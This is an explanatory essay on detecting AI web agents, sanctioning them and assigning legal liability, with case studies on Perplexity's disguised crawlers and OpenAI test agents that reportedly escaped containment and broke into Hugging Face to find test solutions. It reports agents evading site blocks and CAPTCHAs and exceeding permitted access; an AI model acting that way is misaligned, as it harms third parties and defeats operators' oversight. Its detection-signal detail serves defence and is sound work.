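Platforms can check which network a request's internet address belongs to. Few people browse from a data centre, so a request from one probably comes from software. Some companies also sell reputation scores that mark addresses with a history of spam or attacks. Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, found that ChatGPT Agent always reached their test sites through Cloudflare's infrastructure. Two other cloud agents each connected from about 35 networks, and nearly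 all their addresses looked like home connections.

Platforms can also check how a visitor sets up an encrypted connection. Before a browser and a site exchange encrypted data, the browser sends an opening message that lists the encryption methods and options it supports. The list depends on the software, so Chrome's differs from Firefox's, and both differ from that of a simple download tool. ChatGPT Agent's message offered 28 encryption methods, while Chrome on the researchers' own machines offered no more than 15. A visitor that identifies itself as Chrome but sends a message Chrome never sends is probably something else.

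Request headers, the lines of text sent with each request, include the user-agent string, which is easy to fake. They are useful mainly because they can contradict other evidence. One tool that Fayolle and colleagues tested gave an old browser version in its headers, but a script on the page could read the real one. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found in *Whose Agent Are You?* that some agents' headers broke the rules real browsers follow when stating why they are requesting a file.

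Once a page has loaded, its scripts can read details such as the screen size, fonts and number of processor cores. Operators tend to run many copies of the same cloud machine, so their agents share combinations of these details that few people's computers have. ChatGPT Agent's browser showed 13 processor cores and a screen of 1280 by 960 pixels. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) reports the same two values from separate tests and adds that Calibri was the only font the browser listed.

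Timing and pointer movement can help distinguish an agent from a person. Wang and colleagues compared seven agents with 56 students who booked a flight, shopped and posted on a forum. The students' pointers moved continuously across the page, but each agent's pointer jumped straight to the button. Three agents pasted text into boxes, and those that typed left only a few milliseconds between keystrokes.

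*What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues, 2026) traces differences between agents' and people's mouse activity to the software that controls the browser, which does not produce the stream of small movements that a physical mouse does. The absence of these movements is therefore a sign of automation in general and does not show whether an AI model chose the clicks. A change to that software could also remove the signal.

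A site can also set traps, such as a link that people cannot see on the screen. Any visitor that opens it is probably a program reading the page's code. Kang and colleagues built a button that appeared only when the pointer hovered over a panel, and a quiz whose answer buttons were labelled differently in the code than on the screen. An agent that works from the code may press the hidden button without hovering or choose the wrong quiz answer.

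### Cloudflare's test of Perplexity

The best trap for undeclared agents is a whole site that nobody knows about. Cloudflare's *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* (2025) describes how Cloudflare used such sites in August 2025, after customers complained that Perplexity could still read their pages even though they had blocked both of its declared bots.

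Cloudflare put up sites on several newly registered domains that no search engine had indexed. The sites' robots.txt files barred all automated visitors, and firewall rules blocked Perplexity's declared bots. Cloudflare then asked Perplexity what was on the sites and received detailed answers.

According to Cloudflare, when it blocked Perplexity's declared bot, requests arrived from a visitor that looked like Chrome on a Mac and used IP addresses outside Perplexity's published list. Cloudflare estimated that this visitor made 3 to 6 million requests a day across tens of thousands of domains, compared with 20 to 25 million from the declared bot. In the same test, ChatGPT's bot read robots.txt and stopped crawling. Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots.

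Perplexity's *Agents or Bots?* (2025) replies that the company's assistant is not crawling, because it fetches a page only when a user asks a question and neither stores the page nor trains on it. It also says that Cloudflare mistook traffic from Browserbase, which rents out cloud browsers, for Perplexity's. Perplexity said it sent fewer than 45,000 requests a day through Browserbase and complained that Cloudflare would not explain its method.

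The first argument might justify ignoring robots.txt, but not disguising the bot. The sites had blocked two bots, including Perplexity-User, which fetches pages for users, so the owners had already refused the kind of visit that Perplexity was defending.

The second argument is a fair challenge to the daily total. Cloudflare attributed that traffic to Perplexity by a fingerprint, a combination of traits that identifies one piece of software, but did not publish the details. If Perplexity's figure is right, its share of the traffic was around 1%. But this does not explain the test, in which Perplexity's answers described the content of new sites that were not publicly discoverable. The machines that fetched those pages almost certainly did so for Perplexity, whoever owned them.

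### A detector with 99.3% accuracy

Traps miss visitors that don't trigger them, so a platform has to combine the other signals to sort ordinary traffic. Fayolle and colleagues measured how well this works. In January and February 2026 they sent twelve tools to their test sites: three simple scrapers, which download pages without running scripts, three automation tools that drive a real browser, and six AI agents, including OpenClaw, Claude for Chrome and ChatGPT Agent. The researchers also visited the sites by hand.

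They then trained a program on 80% of the records to identify each visitor from its traits, and tested it on the rest. They repeated this ten times and averaged the results.

| Signals | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Encrypted connection | 45.4% |
| Network address | 59.6% |
| Encrypted connection and network address | 80.6% |
| Browser traits, including headers | 93.1% |
| All of these | 99.3% |

The last figure does not cover simple scrapers. The researchers left them out of this part because the scrapers run no page scripts and there were few records of them. That left 1,370 records.

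The program had to identify the exact tool, which is harder than telling people from software, so some of its mistakes would not matter to a rail company. When it used browser traits alone, for example, it only confused two modes of the same agent, BrowserUse, with each other. The paper describes the combined result as near perfect for every class, but gives the error rates for each class only in a chart. The 99.3% figure does not show how often the program mistook a person for an agent.

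The study could not have measured that rate well anyway, because it included only 40 human visits, all made by the researchers in Chrome or Firefox on two Linux machines. Each test would have contained about eight human visits. Even if the program had recognised all 40 as human, its true error rate for people could plausibly be as high as about 7%. Because the visits came from only two machines, they are also much less informative than visits from 40 strangers would be.

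The study is more reliable on the weakness of existing defences. OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome, both running Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, got past every defence on the test sites, including CAPTCHAs and Cloudflare's free tools. Modes meant to make agents less conspicuous often made them more so, because they introduced inconsistencies. However, Claude for Chrome refused to solve one of the CAPTCHAs in 20 attempts, citing its safety guidelines. A CAPTCHA can therefore block the agents a site has least reason to fear while letting others through.

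Other studies report similarly high scores on their own data. Kang and colleagues distinguished between six agents, people and traditional crawlers with 100% accuracy. Wang and colleagues used the F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect detector and falls when the detector misses or mislabels visitors. They scored 0.82 using browser traits alone and 0.999 using behaviour alone.

The detector's score from behaviour alone fell to between 0.63 and 0.80 when it was trained on two of the three tasks and tested on the third. Adding browser traits kept the score above 0.93. A rail company that trained a detector on its fare search would therefore have to test it again on its refund form.

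Many detectors have only two categories, human and bot, and agents fit neither well. Choudhary and colleagues trained four such detectors, and three of them classified 30% to 39% of agent sessions as human. Adding a category for agents removed the problem in their data, though the bots in that data were simulated.

These scores are unlikely to last. *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* (November 2026) reports that a disguised agent passed as human in all 30 test sessions against the detector that Wang and colleagues released.

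### Agents in the user's own browser

Agents that run in the user's own browser, such as Comet or Claude for Chrome, are the hardest to detect. Nearly everything a platform can measure about them, including the IP address and cookies, is the same as for their user. In tests by Fayolle and colleagues, these local agents often opened encrypted connections with the same message as the researchers' own Chrome. Combining that message with the IP address identified cloud agents perfectly but did not reliably identify local ones.

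Browser traits are less useful for detecting agents than the 93.1% suggests. Wang and colleagues found that Claude for Chrome, Browser Use and OpenAI's Atlas had identical fingerprints when run on the same Mac. The students' fingerprints differed from the agents' only because the students used their own computers. If a passenger installs the Claude extension in the Chrome they already use, many of these traits will be the same whether the passenger or Claude is clicking.

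That leaves behaviour, which takes time to observe. Wang and colleagues' combined detector needed about a minute of activity to reach its best performance. Kang and colleagues' detector had an F1 score only somewhat above 0.6 after three requests. An agent may need just four pages to rebook a seat, so it may have finished before the rail company is fairly sure it is an agent.

Real sessions also mix human and agent activity. A passenger might log in, let the agent find a train, then take over to pay. The agents and people in these studies worked separately, so a detector trained on their sessions has to give a single label even when both took part. Pattison and colleagues argue more generally that agents working in browsers where the user has already logged in have undermined sites' ability to tell agents from people. Amazon found a fingerprint for Comet in August 2025, but it worked for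 less than a day.

Commercial tools had little success in a test by Wang and colleagues, who switched on Cloudflare's free controls for AI bots and sent all seven agents to the site. Only Manus, a cloud agent, failed to complete its tasks, probably because it identifies itself and Cloudflare lists it as a verified bot.

During the Comet tests, Cloudflare blocked some requests from Perplexity-User, but these came from Perplexity's servers and were not part of the task. They show that Perplexity's servers can contact a site while Comet is working there, which is relevant to Amazon's accusation that Perplexity misled the appeals court about its servers. They do not show that the servers contacted Amazon.

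### A million sessions

Even a detector that is nearly always right can be wrong about many of the visitors it flags, because people greatly outnumber agents. Suppose the rail site has a million sessions, 2% of them by agents, and the detector misclassifies 0.7% of agent sessions and 0.7% of human sessions. It would flag 19,860 agent sessions and 6,860 human sessions, so about a quarter of its flags would be wrong.

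| | Sessions | Flagged as agents | Passed as people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 20,000 | 19,860 | 140 |
| People | 980,000 | 6,860 | 973,140 |

The detector would catch nearly every agent, but about a quarter of the sessions it flagged (6,860 of 26,720) would belong to people.

The share of flagged sessions that are human depends heavily on how common agents are. It would be only 6% if agents made up 10% of sessions, and 78% if they made up 0.2%. The example assumes that agents make up 2%, which is a guess. That is of the same order as Known Agents' count of assistants that fetch pages for users, but nobody has a good count of agents in users' own browsers.

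The 0.7% is a bigger assumption. It is 100% minus 99.3%, so it treats an average over many kinds of classification error as the chance of mistaking a person for an agent. It also assumes that the detector works as well on new visitors as it did in the laboratory. If the true error rate for people were 7%, which the 40 human visits cannot rule out, the detector would flag 68,600 people, and more than three quarters of its flags would be wrong. For only 1% of flags to be wrong when agents make up 2% of traffic, the detector could flag only about one human session in 5,000.

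If a second check had the same error rate and its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's, it would clear all but about 48 of the 6,860 flagged human sessions and miss only 139 more agents. The real improvement would be smaller, because the same unusual browser can trigger both checks.

A flag that is wrong a quarter of the time may justify slowing a visitor down or asking for confirmation, but it is far too weak to justify closing a passenger's account.

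### People who look like agents

A detector makes mistakes about particular habits and equipment, so the same people will run into trouble repeatedly while most customers never notice. If the mistakes fell at random, the nuisance would be widely shared, and a passenger who used the site once a week would have roughly a 31% chance of at least one false flag in a year.

Detection systems may mistake blind people who use screen readers for agents. These users usually move around a page with the keyboard, so there may be no pointer movement before a click. Dictation software can put a whole sentence into a text box at once, as some agents do. A screen reader may also read out a trap link that is invisible on the screen, unless the site's developers hid it from screen readers too. If the site responds with a visual puzzle, a blind visitor may have no way to continue.

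The studies provide little evidence of how often this happens. Wang and colleagues used 56 volunteers, all undergraduates, and acknowledge that the group does not represent the full range of human behaviour. Choudhary and colleagues took their human data from the mouse movements of people solving CAPTCHAs. A platform should test its detector on people who do not use a mouse before relying on pointer movement.

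Privacy tools can also make human users look like agents. A virtual private network replaces a user's address with one that many strangers share, often in a data centre. Some browsers block scripts or give every site the same standard answers, which protects the user from tracking but removes the details that would make them look like an ordinary customer. People may have good reasons to use these tools, such as hiding from a violent former partner.

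Other people share an address without choosing to, because internet providers that are short of addresses put hundreds or even thousands of customers behind a single one. Giotsas and Fayed, in *One IP address, many users*, found in Cloudflare's traffic that sites limited requests from such addresses three times as often as requests from other addresses. Yet the median share of requests that Cloudflare classed as automated was nearly the same, at 4.8% for the shared addresses and 4.7% for the rest.

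Much of Africa and Central and Southeast Asia depends on shared IP addresses, because North American and European organisations received most of the supply decades ago. A limit of one fare check per address every ten minutes could therefore shut out a whole neighbourhood in Lagos while hardly affecting a household in Ohio. This is another reason for sites to count requests per logged-in user where they can.

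### Measuring everyone

The rail company in the example has to examine the 980,000 human sessions to find the 20,000 agent ones. Wang and colleagues' detector used 418 features of the browser and 50 of the visitor's behaviour. Much of this data can also distinguish one person from another, which is why advertisers collect it too. Kang and colleagues cite a study of 150,000 users in which browsing behaviour alone reduced people's anonymity by 78% to 85% within the first minute of a session.

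Passengers have little control over this detection because, although they can delete a cookie, they cannot easily change how they type. In the EU, a site generally needs consent to read information from a visitor's device unless this is strictly necessary for a service the visitor requested. Protecting an account from thieves might meet that test, but checking whether someone reading a timetable is an agent seems much harder to justify.

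A platform could limit the intrusion by starting with the IP address, TLS handshake and headers, which it receives with every request. It could run the more revealing scripts only when a visitor is about to pay or change a booking, and delete the record of mouse movements once it has decided whether the visitor is an agent. However, many platforms buy detection from a company that serves thousands of other sites. That company can recognise agents more easily if it follows each visitor from site to site, so it has a commercial reason to keep the data.

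## Sanctions and liability when an agent breaks the rules

When the rail company finds an agent breaking its rules, it has to decide how to respond. Suppose a passenger can't choose between six afternoon trains, so the agent reserves a seat on each. The site holds an unpaid seat for 15 minutes, and the agent renews each reservation when it lapses. The company's rules forbid this because trains appear full to other passengers and then leave with empty seats.

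### From a warning to a lawsuit

| Response | Who bears it | Evidence the company should have |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Hardly anyone | Any sign that something is wrong |
| Slowing the visits | The user, and sometimes strangers at the same internet address | A count of requests |
| Demanding human confirmation | The user, for a minute | A detector's flag, or just a risky action |
| Blocking the session | The user, who may lose unfinished work | A record of the forbidden act in that session |
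| Suspending the user's account | The user, even when acting by hand | Repeated breaches after a warning that reached the user |
| Removing the operator from a trusted list | Everyone who uses that operator's agents | A pattern across many users, or misconduct by the operator itself |
| Suing | The user or the operator | Proof of every element of a legal claim |

A warning works only if it reaches somebody who can act on it. If the message appears only on the page, the model may be the only reader, and it might leave the message out of its report to the user. The company should also email the passenger and, if the agent signs its requests, write to the operator.

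The company can slow visits or ask for confirmation without knowing whether the visitor is software. A person who reserves six seats by hand does the same damage as an agent that does so, and asking "Which of these trains do you want?" fixes the problem in either case. If the detector flags an innocent customer, that customer loses a few seconds.

Blocking a session can do more harm than the company intends. If an agent is rebooking a passenger and has given up the morning seat but not yet taken an afternoon one, the block leaves the passenger with no seat. The company should let the current step finish or restore the old booking. But if an agent seems to be emptying a stolen account, the company should block it first and explain later.

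Suspending the account is much harsher, since the passenger may lose access to tickets they have already paid for. Pattison and colleagues report that Nikita Bier, head of product at the social network X, threatened to ban users who experimented with OpenClaw-style automated access. A platform that can recognise agents can take the milder step of barring them from the account while leaving it open to its owner. Full suspension then makes sense mainly for people who told their agent to break the rule or kept using it after a warning.

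Removing an operator from a trusted list affects people who did nothing wrong, and on many sites at once when the list belongs to a network company such as Cloudflare. One passenger's agent holding six seats could not justify that. If thousands of agents began hoarding seats after a software update and the operator ignored complaints, removal would be reasonable, because only the operator could fix the fault.

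Suspending a user's account can be a harsher response than a lawsuit. Amazon's case against Perplexity has so far had little effect on Comet's users, whereas suspending their Amazon accounts would have hurt them the same day.

### Penalties the user cannot see

Platforms can also punish an agent without telling anyone. In March 2025 Cloudflare introduced a tool that leads unwelcome crawlers into a maze of AI-written decoy pages, which people browsing the site don't see. A platform can also load pages slowly for agents, leave out search results or show them old prices.

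Serving decoys to a crawler that has ignored a site's instructions is defensible, because they waste its operator's money and mislead no customer. It is much harder to justify serving them to a user's agent. If a rail site falsely tells the agent that the four o'clock train is full, the passenger travels at six without knowing that the earlier train had seats. Openly blocking the agent would have been better for the passenger, who could then have looked for a seat by hand.

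Pattison and colleagues argue that hiding such treatment may break section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which forbids unfair or deceptive business practices in the United States. Deception has three elements:

1. The company makes a misleading statement or leaves something out.
2. A reasonable consumer would be misled.
3. The point is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what the consumer buys or does.

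Suppose the rail company sells a $12 monthly membership with "live fares on every route" but gives members' agents yesterday's fares. The advertisement is misleading, and someone who joined so that an agent could watch fares would not have paid for yesterday's. The third element gets easier to prove as more people choose services by how well their agents can use them.

The argument is weaker for a free site that promised nothing. A platform could also cite a clause against bots in its terms, but someone who reads that bots may be blocked has little reason to expect false prices.

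To be unfair, a practice must cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh. It need not involve a misleading statement. Secrecy makes the injury hard to avoid, because a user who doesn't know that a site is degrading the agent has no reason to switch sites. A two-second delay is not a substantial injury, but a loss of a few dollars on each of a million tickets could be, because the FTC counts small losses to large numbers of people. Pattison and colleagues accept that the claim fails where security, fraud prevention, privacy or the protection of infrastructure justifies the restriction.

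Only the FTC can enforce section 5, so a passenger who wanted to sue would need a state consumer law instead.

A platform can say that it has restricted a session without saying how it recognised the agent. This addresses the best argument for secrecy, which is that cheats who learn which signal gave them away will remove it. The platform should never show invented information in a logged-in customer's session, because its detector will sometimes be wrong and the customer may act on it.

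### Whether an agent's click accepts the terms

To hold the passenger to its terms of service, the rail company has to show that the passenger accepted them. This is easy if the passenger personally opened the account and ticked a box, but less clear if the agent did both.

American statutes allowed automated systems to form contracts long before AI agents existed. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which every state except New York has adopted in some form, they can do so even if no person reviewed their actions. A federal statute of 2000 also requires the system's action to be legally attributable to the person it would bind. An agent can therefore accept terms by clicking, and disputes will be about who the click is attributable to.

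A passenger who sends an agent to buy a ticket should expect it to accept the ordinary conditions of sale, as a human assistant would, but would not expect it to accept a $90 annual membership. It would be sensible to bind the passenger to the conditions of sale and not the membership, but the company sees only the click and doesn't know what the passenger asked for. The company can protect itself by sending unusual terms to the passenger's phone.

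*Building Responsible AI Agents* (Melcher, Culp and Harned) advises developers to have the agent pause and show the platform's terms to its user before accepting them or, at a minimum, log the terms it accepted and show them to the user afterwards. Showing the terms afterwards does little for the user unless the platform lets them withdraw. The advice is also in the developer's interest, because a platform that has no contract with the user may pursue the developer instead.

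A platform that bans agents can hardly argue both that an agent had no right to act for the user and that the agent's click bound the user.

Even accepted terms have limits. In *Meta v. Bright Data* (2024), a federal court in California held that Meta's terms did not prohibit a company from collecting public data while logged out. An agent that reads the public timetable without logging in may be in a similar position. If the operator never accepted the terms, the platform has to argue that the operator knowingly induced its users to break them. After a letter like Amazon's, the operator could not deny knowing about the terms.

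Contract damages normally cover only the loss that the breach caused. If a passenger's agent opens four pages, the company loses almost nothing, so its practical remedy is to restrict the passenger's account. Lawsuits make more sense against companies that break the terms on a large scale. LinkedIn's long dispute with hiQ, for example, ended in an agreed judgment of $500,000.

### Harm to the servers

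Trespass to chattels is the civil wrong of interfering with someone else's movable property, and American courts have applied it to servers. The claim doesn't require a contract, so a platform can bring it against an operator that never accepted its terms. But the platform has to show harm to the system itself.

How much harm a system's owner must show depends on whether a court follows *eBay v. Bidder's Edge*, where the threat of more crawlers was enough, or the stricter *Intel v. Hamidi*. Intel argued that its staff had wasted time reading a former employee's mass emails, but a divided court reasoned that the content of the messages had caused this, not any damage to the computers. The court accepted *eBay* as a case about threatened overload. *Hamidi* should carry more weight in California because it comes from the state's highest court, while *eBay* comes from a federal trial court applying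 state law.

By that standard, the agent with six reservations commits no trespass, because the company loses sales but its servers work as well as before. Lost advertising doesn't count either. The thousand agents that check a fare every minute could commit a trespass if their 17 requests a second measurably slow the site. No single user causes more than a thousandth of that load, so the claim makes sense only against the operator.

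In comments appended to McCarthy's article, Goldman sees no easy answer in trespass cases like these. Server owners need some legal power to fend off hostile visitors, but they will claim more of it than they need, and ordinary people could break the law just by visiting a site without checking its rules. The requirement of real harm in *Hamidi* is a good compromise because it protects an owner whose site is struggling under the load, but not one who merely dislikes a competitor's software.

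### User, operator or both

Under agency law, an employer is liable for harm an employee causes while doing the employer's work, but not for harm caused while the employee is off on personal business. The employer is also liable for acts it authorised or later ratified, and for its own carelessness in choosing or supervising the employee, according to *How to Count AIs*, by Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026).

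An employer can be liable for a worker's act even if it had prohibited that act. In an English case of 1862, a London bus company had forbidden its drivers to race or obstruct rival buses. One driver did so anyway and caused an accident, and the company had to pay because he had been trying to win passengers for it. An AI agent that holds six seats to be sure of getting one is in a similar position, because it uses a forbidden method for its user's purpose.

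That reasoning would make the passenger pay, which seems harsh. The bus company could train its drivers and dismiss the reckless ones, but a passenger can do neither with a commercial agent. Liability should depend on both whose purpose the agent was serving and who could have prevented the harm, and the errand test identifies only the first.

| What went wrong | Who should bear the loss |
|---|---|
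| The user told the agent to hoard seats | The user, and the operator too if it ignored earlier complaints |
| The instruction was clear, but the agent cancelled the colleague's seat | The operator |
| The user asked for "a good hotel" and the agent booked a very expensive one | Mostly the operator, if it asked for no confirmation |
| Hidden text in a hotel review hijacked the agent | The attacker if anyone can find them, otherwise the operator, and the site if it had ignored reports of the text |
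| The operator kept the pages for its own use | The operator |

The colleague who loses a seat shouldn't have to work out which row applies. The simplest rule is that the operator compensates outsiders first, then recovers the money from a user who gave a wrongful instruction. The operator is easier to find than the user, more likely to be able to pay, and able to correct the fault for everyone. Many operators disclaim responsibility in their terms, but those terms bind users, not the colleague or the rail company.

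Operators would object that this makes them insurers of their customers' bad behaviour, and they would probably raise prices or have their agents refuse more tasks. Some of those increases and refusals would be worthwhile. Capping liability for ordinary consumer errors and requiring insurance would keep the cost predictable. People who run their own agents at home would be both user and operator, and could insure themselves as drivers do.

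A company can't avoid liability by treating its software as a separate party. In 2024 Air Canada argued before a Canadian tribunal that its chatbot, which had given a customer wrong information about bereavement fares, was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay the customer.

### A legal entity for agents

Arbel and colleagues propose creating a separate legal entity for agents. They start with a hypothetical case in which a user lets an agent speed up their home internet connection. The agent launches 17 copies of itself and consults other companies' models. Three months later, the FBI arrives because something in this group has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and each company says its own software followed instructions.

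They distinguish "thin" identity, which links every action to a responsible human, from "thick" identity, which picks out an agent, or a group of agents, with stable goals so that the law can penalise the agent itself. They argue that human responsibility alone is not enough because owners often can't predict or monitor what capable agents do. Similarly, when a shop worker commits murder, the law holds the worker responsible, and not just the shop.

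One proposed solution is the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AI systems run. It would hold property, make contracts and be sued in its own name. Its human owners would be on public record. An AI manager would need a digital certificate to act on the A-corp's behalf, and could delegate limited powers to other agents.

The A-corp would also own the money and computing power that its agents need for their goals. A court order to pay damages would leave the agents with fewer resources, so they would have a reason to obey the law even if they did not care about it. Arbel and colleagues expect agents to share control only with others that have the same goals. Badly organised A-corps would lose their resources and disappear.

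The proposal is more elaborate than necessary for an agent that books trains, since the rail company can already sue the company that operates the agent. It is better suited to agents that trade or run a business for months without supervision. It is still uncertain whether such agents would respond to fines as companies do.

Operators could also use A-corps to avoid paying for harm. An operator might put each agent into an entity with $500 in its account and let the entity go bankrupt after an accident. Arbel and colleagues say that owners could still be responsible where they could reasonably have averted the harm, but the victim would have to prove that they could have. A minimum level of insurance would be a more dependable safeguard.

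### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running to test their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face. It took more than a week to establish who was responsible, even though OpenAI was both the user and the operator, which should have made this easy.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials. The company had found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its site. It used AI to reconstruct the intruder's actions from more than 17,000 recorded events but could not tell which model was behind the intrusion.

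According to Lowenstein Sandler's *What the latest disclosure means for organizations deploying AI agents*, OpenAI's staff found evidence in the company's own system logs over the weekend of 18 July and told Hugging Face on 20 July. By then Hugging Face had gone to the FBI, and about ten days had passed since the agents reportedly left their test environment. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible, including one it had not released. The models had been looking for the solutions to the test.

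An A-corp certificate would have done little to speed this up. An agent shows a certificate when it wants others to recognise a contract or a payment, and an agent that is breaking in has no reason to show one. Hugging Face learned who was responsible because OpenAI had kept logs, read them and admitted responsibility. A less scrupulous company might have deleted the logs or said nothing, which is a strong argument for making record-keeping and disclosure compulsory.

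OpenAI took the unreleased model out of research use and brought in outside reviewers, including the evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research. It also found that its models had used exposed credentials to enter accounts on other services. *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* reports that the company had sent incident notices to 100 outside organisations by 30 September. Around the same time, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling confidential information, one of whom had been its contact with METR and Redwood. The Associated Press reported in October 2026 that the researchers dispute the company's account. Whichever side is right, the episode is a reason not to let operators control how outsiders investigate them.

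Hugging Face chose not to sue, at least for now. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, wanted US law amended to deal with such attacks, according to eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*. He asked OpenAI to provide $100 million of computing power for building defences and to release the details of the attack, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. OpenAI also gave Hugging Face access to its programme for security defenders. Victims with such ties to an AI company may prefer a deal to a lawsuit, but a deal sets no legal precedent for later victims.

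On 4 August, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records of the Hugging Face breach (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*). Alabama issued a subpoena later that month, and California followed around the start of October. Delaware had served one by 2 November (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*), a year after it approved OpenAI's restructuring as a for-profit company. None of these inquiries appears to have led to a penalty yet.

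Alabama is investigating OpenAI under the state's consumer-protection law, according to Kanchwala's *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*. That law is an odd fit because the direct victim was another company. The federal anti-hacking statute seems a better fit, but it requires intent, and nobody at OpenAI intended to hack Hugging Face, as Mondaq's *When AI Becomes the Hacker* points out.

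Negligence is a better basis for liability because it depends on whether OpenAI took reasonable care to contain its agents, not on what anyone wanted. For the test, OpenAI had deliberately made the models less likely to refuse hacking tasks, so it had strong reason to contain them well. A legislature could go further and make a company pay for the damage however careful it was, as the law does for blasting with explosives. That rule would suit tests of hacking ability, where outsiders bear the risk and have no say in it.

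The agents were pursuing a goal that OpenAI had set, by means it had not allowed. OpenAI might argue that they were on a detour, since cheating defeats the purpose of a test, but the bus company could have said much the same about its driver. If operators could escape liability on that ground, they would do so nearly every time an agent misunderstood a task. In *When AI Becomes the Threat Actor* (2026), Clyde & Co likewise expects legal responsibility to stay with the organisations that develop, deploy or control such systems.

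Cases like this are likely to become more common. According to Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*, Anthropic has disclosed that its models breached three companies' systems, and Meta has disclosed that one of its models hacked another company during testing.

### Notice, reasons and appeals

The rail company knows who its customers are, so it should warn the passenger before restricting their account. Hugging Face could not have done this because it had yet to identify the intruder. The warning should say which rule the agent broke, when, and what will happen if the agent breaks it again. Citing only "unusual activity" is not enough, because the passenger can't correct or dispute something so vague.

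European law already requires something like this from some platforms. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a service that hosts users' content must explain any suspension based on that content. Larger platforms must also accept complaints, free of charge, for six months and may not use software alone to decide them. These rules would help a user whose agent posted something on a social network, but probably not the passenger, whose agent posted nothing.

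Appeals need to be quick enough to help the person appealing. A passenger whose train leaves at five gains nothing from a decision next week, so the company should let them finish the booking by hand while it considers the complaint. Someone with access to the session's log, rather than the detector, should decide the appeal. If the detector wrongly flagged a person as an agent, the company should correct its records so that it doesn't repeat the error.

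The penalty should fall on whoever can prevent a repeat, and should end once they have done so. If a booking company bans an operator's agents for hoarding seats and the operator fixes the fault that caused it, continuing the ban protects nobody. The operator should have to show that the new version behaves differently, for instance in a test on a copy of the booking site. If it has promised a fix twice before and the hoarding resumed each time, the booking company can fairly demand a longer trial period.

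A hobby forum cannot run an appeals department, but it can provide an email address for appeals and have them reviewed by a moderator who did not make the original decision. It may reasonably require that a person write the appeal, because an agent can produce complaints faster than volunteers can read them.
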